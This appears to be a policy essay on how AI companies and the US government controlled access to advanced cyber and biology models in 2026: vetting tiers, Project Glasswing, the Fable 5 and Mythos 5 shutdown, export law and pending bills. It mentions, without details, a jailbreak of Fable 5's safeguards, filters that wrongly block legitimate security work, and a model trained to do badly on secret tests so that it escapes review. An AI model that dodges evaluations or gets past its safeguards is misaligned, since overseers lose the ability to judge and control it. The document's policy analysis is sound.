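Suppose a penetration testing firm and a researcher who works alone both apply to join. Customers hire the firm to break into their systems and report how it got in, and it is accredited by CREST, an industry body. The researcher earns bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws.

The researcher and the firm could both have Defense Access within days. The researcher shows an original photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. The firm supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and an administrator applies on behalf of everyone. Participants must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they will also need a phishing-resistant login method. Anyone who steals a key gets its owner's access. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals used a company's stolen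 key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Of the two applicants, only the firm can apply for Red Team Access, because it isn't open to individuals. The firm can offer its accreditation as evidence. It must also declare that it checks its staff's backgrounds, controls their devices and limits their outgoing network connections. While it waits for a decision, it can use Defense Access if it qualifies. If the firm is approved, up to 75 people from the team named in the application can use Red Team Access.

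A firm admitted to a tier still needs a second approval before it can use Claude to test its customers' systems, because a tier covers only work on an organisation's own systems. Anthropic aims to decide on this approval in about a week. A company officer has to sign off, and customers may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Without this last rule, the firm could let unvetted customers use the model and would itself be deciding who gets access.

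The researcher can confirm that a flaw is real but cannot get the tier meant for developing attack tools, regardless of his or her certificates or discoveries. He or she could become eligible by setting up a company. A small testing firm normally needs a registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent proof of its work, but it can skip all three if it has a recent credit in its own name in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A discovery can therefore help a company qualify but not an individual, although Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval to applicants who meet the requirements.

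AI companies have some reason to prefer organisations to people who work alone, because colleagues may notice misuse and a firm has contracts to lose. This justifies asking more of people who work alone, such as a reference or closer monitoring, but it doesn't justify excluding all of them.

### OpenAI's programmes and the NTI framework

OpenAI began its cyber programme in February 2026, two months before Anthropic. OpenAI bases access on identity and trust, and at first it offered its more permissive models by invitation. In April, its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating companies, most of them banks and technology or security firms. OpenAI also gave American and British government evaluators GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work. At the end of that month it restricted the model to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa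 (2026), a security website.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. Applicants must show who they are, that they are authorised to apply for their institution, and that the research fits the institution's mission. The institution needs a way for staff to report misconduct and a named person to watch for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and pay third parties' claims if someone uses its access in breach of the terms.

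OpenAI may suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks this necessary to protect its services "or its business". Anthropic describes a narrower power, which depends on a breach of policy. A university that has built a project around OpenAI's model could lose access for a commercial reason.

OpenAI takes separate applications for GPT-Rosalind, which it recommends to organisations that need its most capable biology models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another scheme, for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company and request an application through their account representative. Under this scheme, the models give more detail on dual-use subjects but still block help with weapons. Because the scheme requires a commercial relationship before the safety review, a good laboratory that isn't a customer can't apply.

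*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a proposal published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), covers specialised tools such as models that predict how a virus will behave. Carter and Butchello sort the tools by danger and then consider whether the user will get a full copy or only send requests to a model that the developer hosts.

| Danger of the tool | Who may have a full copy | Who may use a hosted version |
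|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A developer that hosts a tool can vet users less strictly because it can monitor how they use the tool and cut off their access. Someone with a full copy can remove the tool's safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can never get it back.

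The checks become stricter as the danger rises. For the least dangerous tools, an institutional email address may be enough. For more dangerous ones, the developer checks a government ID or holds a video call, and looks for signs of scientific work such as publications. Before sharing a full copy of the most dangerous tools, the developer reads grant documents or contacts a colleague who knows the project.

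Carter and Butchello warn that such checks favour rich, established institutions over new and poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. They want flexible criteria, and one of the experts they interviewed wanted a person to review applications instead of leaving the decision to software. Under their framework, someone without a well-known employer could support their application by taking part in a relevant scientific group. Anthropic's higher tiers don't give individuals this option.

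### Who got Mythos first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

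Project Glasswing gave the model to eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to 9to5Mac (2026), Anthropic added about 150 more in June, reportedly including Samsung and NATO.

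Anthropic argued that its partners' systems make up a very large share of what attackers can target. When Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, the fix protects people who will never use Mythos. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. It promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

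Critics saw vetting as a new kind of power for AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It also noted that selective access lets the two companies make money from hacking tools while keeping them from criminals.

The lists of partners give the charge some support. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks appear on both Anthropic's list of launch partners and OpenAI's April list. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access could help them against smaller rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services. But these companies also run or protect much of the world's software. A gatekeeper who cared only about security would probably have chosen most of them, so the lists alone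 can't show which motive counted for more.

Some firms also advertise their admission. Escape, which sells automated security testing, announced that it had joined Anthropic's programme and quoted its chief technology officer on the benefits. Customers may well take this as a sign of quality, though Anthropic was only deciding whether to trust the firm with a model. Nobody seems to have measured whether admitted firms have since won more business or found flaws that others missed.

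The October rules address part of the criticism. An accredited firm can now apply under published criteria without knowing anyone at Anthropic, and even an individual with Defense Access can use Mythos. But the launch partners had a six-month lead, and Anthropic said that existing Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access, which newcomers can reach only through the joint review with the government. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind, but for now the company decides whom to admit.

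### Wrongly blocked work

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the public, with filters that passed some high-risk requests to an older model. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filters might also divert some legitimate security work.

The German blogger Sebastian van de Meer ran into these filters in September, when a weaker model replaced Claude Opus 5.5 while he was working. He explains in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can react to text the user never wrote. He applied to the programme that day and got in. AppSec Santa describes another researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved in the afternoon.

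Filters may still block approved users from doing work their tier allows. Vetting also leaves one of the main uncertainties unresolved, because checking a passport establishes who the user is but not whether they own the code they are testing. Anthropic's usage policy lets people test systems they own, but a filter can't determine who owns the code, as KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) points out.

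Joining also carries a privacy risk, because most participants have to let Anthropic keep their security analyses, which may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. KIberblick advises companies to consult their privacy and security staff before joining. If many organisations join, the stored analyses will become a valuable target for thieves.

Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it refuses or how often its filters block harmless work. The known cases come from people who got in or complained online, so they may leave out people who gave up quietly after a refusal. Attackers are probably rare among applicants, so many of those refused may be honest, but only an audit of both refusals and approvals could show how many.

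### Misuse by people with real credentials

In September, Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude for biology work that could support weapons development. All of the users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.

One group wanted help with a grant application for a military institute to make chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the original requests. In another case, the filters restricted a researcher planning bird flu experiments to Anthropic's weakest models, which helped mainly with clerical tasks. But someone else used a much stronger model, Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application on relatives of smallpox in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. In two other cases, the filters interfered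 little with researchers working on venoms and toxins for largely medical purposes.

The scientists had used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, which was a clearer breach than anything in their biology research. Anthropic concluded that filters cannot reliably detect intent in such research, and that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

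The cases support only part of that conclusion. Vetting would expose an impostor who invented a laboratory. But a state research programme can supply the evidence that NTI's strictest checks require: a real laboratory, grant documents and a colleague to vouch for the applicant. The scientist may not even be lying, since most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme that Anthropic cites, thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

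Excluding everyone from adversarial states would stop a lot of harmless research. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to those states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Credentials in computer security have a similar weakness. A record of bug bounties is good evidence of skill, but the same person can report one flaw and exploit another. One extortionist claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into.

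These are reasons to test trusted access programmes at least as carefully as public releases. In October 2026 *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, found that developers evaluate these programmes less consistently than public releases. GovAI listed evaluating them first among its priorities.

Vetted users get a model with fewer restrictions, so if testers show that the public version refuses a dangerous request, they still don't know what an approved scientist could get from the same model. They would have to test the version that scientist uses, and also submit false applications to see whether the company approves them.

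### How long the gate holds

A company can vet users only while they need its computers to run its models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the best of these are some months behind the leading closed models. In February OpenAI expected that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as one reason for helping defenders first.

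For some simple security work, closed models have already lost their lead over open-weight ones. In November a developer described asking Claude Code to look for easy security flaws in his own project. According to KIberblick, Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the filters stopped the work. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the European Union. This is one person's account, and he didn't say which Claude model he had used. But if an attacker could get the same help from GLM 5.3, blocking it in Claude hardly lowers the chance of an attack. KIberblick adds that, according to the FBI, attackers prefer models without such safeguards.

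Vetting users may still be useful for harder work. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, which is encouraging, although the company may have missed some.

The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders use it. In October, six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic (2026) reported that partners had found many flaws but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. Finding flaws had become easier than ever, but verifying them was slower. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws a month and fix 400. After six months, 3,600 remain unfixed, and attackers could find them once they have a comparable model. Admitting more people to search for flaws would make that number grow faster unless they also helped with repairs. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans and proposed fixes, which is a sensible response.

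Limiting access may also slow the development of open-weight models, because developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says seven Chinese laboratories did this covertly with Claude, and it attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. A distilled model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that it can gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even if the exchanges contain little about either subject.

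Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But if it is right, restricting a model to vetted users denies competitors the material to train a version that anyone could download, as well as limiting who can get answers from the original.

How well one company's vetting works also depends on what other companies do. Marshall and colleagues report that some models freely give out high-risk biological information while others refuse harmless questions. They propose a shared minimum standard, which would stop the most permissive company from determining what everyone can access. The standard would apply only to developers who adopted it, and they could not recall models that people had already downloaded.

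AI companies could test each strong new open-weight model on the cyber tasks they block, and unblock those it already does well. Defenders would then need vetting only for tasks where a closed model still helps attackers more than open-weight models do.

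## The United States government's control of access to AI models in 2026

The US government can restrict an AI model itself, and it first planned to do so through export law. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the Commerce Department's control list. Weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. The rule also capped exports of advanced chips to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

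Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes how President Trump revoked a 2023 order that included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect developers' safety test results. So when officials became alarmed about a model in June 2026, they had no control list entry for models and no published procedure for restricting one.

### Executive Order 14409

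Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models reach that level, after consulting other officials.

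The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The public might wait much longer than 30 days, since the partners get access first.

The law firm Latham & Watkins points out in its summary that the order does not define trusted partners. The firm also warns that developers of models with strong cyber skills will probably have to ask the government whether the order covers them, because the test for coverage is classified.

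The order expressly does not authorise the government to require a licence to develop or release a model. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks officials have misused the process can't sue under it. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and the accountability that comes with it.

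The NSA is well qualified to judge a model's hacking ability, since it finds and exploits software flaws. But as in the cryptography dispute, it also has an interest in the outcome, because early access to a powerful hacking model could help it spy. The order calls for limits on how officials use the models but leaves them to be defined in the framework.

It is less clear whether the government has enough skilled staff. The order expands hiring through the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme that had hired only ten people by then, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order relies on existing budgets and doesn't explain what resources the testing would need. It also warns that storing details of many companies' models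 together in government systems could attract attackers. The scheme is voluntary, so it will miss any major developer that declines to take part.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 10 June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that advanced models should have to undergo testing by qualified outsiders. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if testing showed it was unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

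Two days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on a single company without rulemaking. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. According to Anthropic, the letter barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide within hours. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter.

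On 26 June the government partly relented and let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5, the public model, remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

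Anthropic's shutdown ended on 1 July, after nineteen days by policy consultant Michelle De Mooy's count (*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). Axios reported on 8 July that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

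David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the government's side in public. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that could help make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Sacks said the company refused. He called the export control a reluctant last resort. The partner was reportedly Amazon, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

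Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about these before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too. The company had never promised that nobody could get past its safeguards. It called its approach "defense in depth", which meant making jailbreaks narrow or expensive and watching for attackers who found one (Padmanabhan, 2026, *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access*). It did not think one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model offered to hundreds of millions of people.

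The two sides disagreed about Δ*p*, the term in the break-even rule for how much the shutdown lowered the chance of an attack. The shutdown achieved almost nothing if GPT-5.5 gave attackers the same help, but it may have prevented serious harm if the jailbreak exposed much more of Fable 5's hacking ability. Attackers could have used the jailbreak, which was a good reason not to publish it. But an independent expert could have tried the same requests on both models in private and told the public which side was right.

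There is little outside evidence. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the facts justified the action. He knows the field well, but this was his impression rather than a survey result. But Amazon's warning is harder to dismiss because the company invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, which gave it a financial reason to keep the model on sale, although Amazon also develops its own models.

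Whichever side was right about the jailbreak, banning foreigners was a poor way to address it, because an American criminal could use it too. The ban also covered foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped to fix the problem, and allied governments that were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. A week earlier, Trump had directed agencies by memorandum to make sure that no company could switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country that relies on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

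Some people suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon was already fighting the company in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that he had been right to drop it. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against a grudge, since it shows that officials were also worried about a company they weren't fighting. But they only asked OpenAI to limit a release, after ordering Anthropic to withdraw models that people were already using.

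The government allowed the stronger model, Mythos 5, to return before Fable 5. That order is consistent with Sacks's account, because he objected to the safeguards on a public model, and vetted defenders need fewer safeguards than anonymous customers.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The Commerce Department can require an export licence only for an export, and it is unclear whether typing a question into Fable 5 from abroad counts as one. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models served. Its other basis was a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

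The government might try to control the model's weights, its answers or any use of it. Rozenshtein argues that the weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Over time, it could drive away people the American AI industry needs.

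Some answers might also count as exports. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a listed item, so instructions for building a listed hacking tool could qualify. But the letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers or listed items. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that an answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and that the department has said potential access to technology is not a release.

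That leaves use of the model, which the letter seems to have covered. The deemed-export rule applies only when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign national. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question never sees its code or weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote use of controlled technology under export law, which suggests that members doubted existing law covered it. The department's November rule on remote access concerns computing power, so it doesn't settle whether export law covers a model's answers.

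The government's best reply is that distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers, could eventually transfer the technology. In response, the essay compares distillation with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the original source code. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so it could justify limits on bulk use, but it is a weak reason to stop a Canadian engineer from asking for help with one bug.

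Rozenshtein thinks the government's legal theory is plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. Sanctions law would not have been simpler to use. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model and its answers.

On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in the federal court in Washington. It argued that letting someone use a model remotely is not a release, and it also raised the point about informational materials. The restriction ended eight days later, and there seems to have been no ruling on the merits by early December. A judge may end the case because there is nothing left to restore, much as courts ended Daniel Bernstein's encryption case and the Dutch flu case without settling the main question. The 2018 export control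 law also exempts decisions under it from the main statute that people use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but it can't ask a judge to decide only whether the decision was reasonable.

Bernstein's early victories rested on free speech, but courts have not settled whether the same protection covers model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights should include First Amendment protections whatever courts decide.

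### A framework the public cannot read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around their August deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House then said it would keep the framework secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The government does not appear to have published the framework since.

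The test questions should stay secret, because a developer who obtained them could train a model to do badly on them and escape review. De Mooy accepts this, but she points out that companies could long see from export rules which encryption key lengths needed a licence, even though the government kept its assessment methods classified. The table compares her demands with what officials could reasonably withhold.

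| Subject | What De Mooy wants published | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The abilities that trigger a review and the evidence required | Test questions and detailed scores |
| Timing | When the clock starts, the maximum length and the possible outcomes | Nothing obvious |
| Trusted partners | The criteria for choosing them | Weaknesses in a partner's systems |
| Results | Yearly figures, and prompt notice of any restriction with its basis | Technical findings that would help an attacker |

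A published trigger could be the amount of computing used to train a model. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25. Developers know how much computing they will use before training starts, which makes planning easy. But De Mooy warns that better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing, and that further training can add abilities with little computing. She would use a computing threshold only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

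She also wants a model to be released automatically if the review runs past its deadline, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. This is a reasonable way to make officials finish on time when the model runs on a company's own servers, because the company can still withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June. It would be reckless for open weights, which nobody can recall. If officials miss the deadline for an open-weight model, a different official should decide the case quickly.

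The choice of trusted partners needs published criteria most urgently, because early access can be worth a lot of money. By August about 100 organisations had access, according to De Mooy, and the government had not published how it chose them. A small security firm that is left out can't tell whether it was assessed and rejected or officials didn't know it existed. OpenAI said in June that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from informing officials as a courtesy to letting them veto partners. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

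The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. It worries that a president could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or favour a company in which his family had invested. It doesn't claim that either has happened. It also accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

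The administration can answer that no law compels a developer to join and that GPT-5.6 was on general release within two weeks. But a developer that refuses knows the government can send it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. OpenAI complied in June even though it had judged the model did not cross its own risk threshold. It said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

Days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

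In December a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed deadlines with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will set up a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

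The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also hire their own auditors. In September a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate to make audits compulsory and independent, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). None of the new deadlines requires the government to publish its own framework.

### The bills before Congress

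Congress could replace all this with a law, but it has moved slowly. By mid-September, committees had approved 11 AI bills and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to propose a "kill switch" for AI, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

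*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Standard for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
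| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with power to block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

The MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding for developers, but a regulator that can block a model but has no binding standards to apply must rely more on its own judgement in each case. Trahan's earlier version, introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte as sponsor, would have set uniform national rules to avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the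 three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would require evaluators to test models before a company used them internally and before release, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to keep meaningful oversight of the work. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. For more than a year, an official could therefore stop a model before the standards for judging it existed, which was also the main complaint about the June letter.

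Hashim and colleagues describe no appeal process in any of the three. If the final law doesn't include one, a developer could probably challenge a refusal under the ordinary statute on agency decisions, which would give it more protection than export law does. But judges would tend to defer to the government on national security, as they have since *Egan*, and a lawsuit can easily outlast a model's lead over its competitors. A better law would add an independent appeal panel that has to decide within a few weeks. It would also let organisations appeal when officials refuse them access, since a developer may have little reason to appeal for a rejected customer.

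Any bill that has not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which may help Schiff and Trahan, but Trump could veto any bill that passes.
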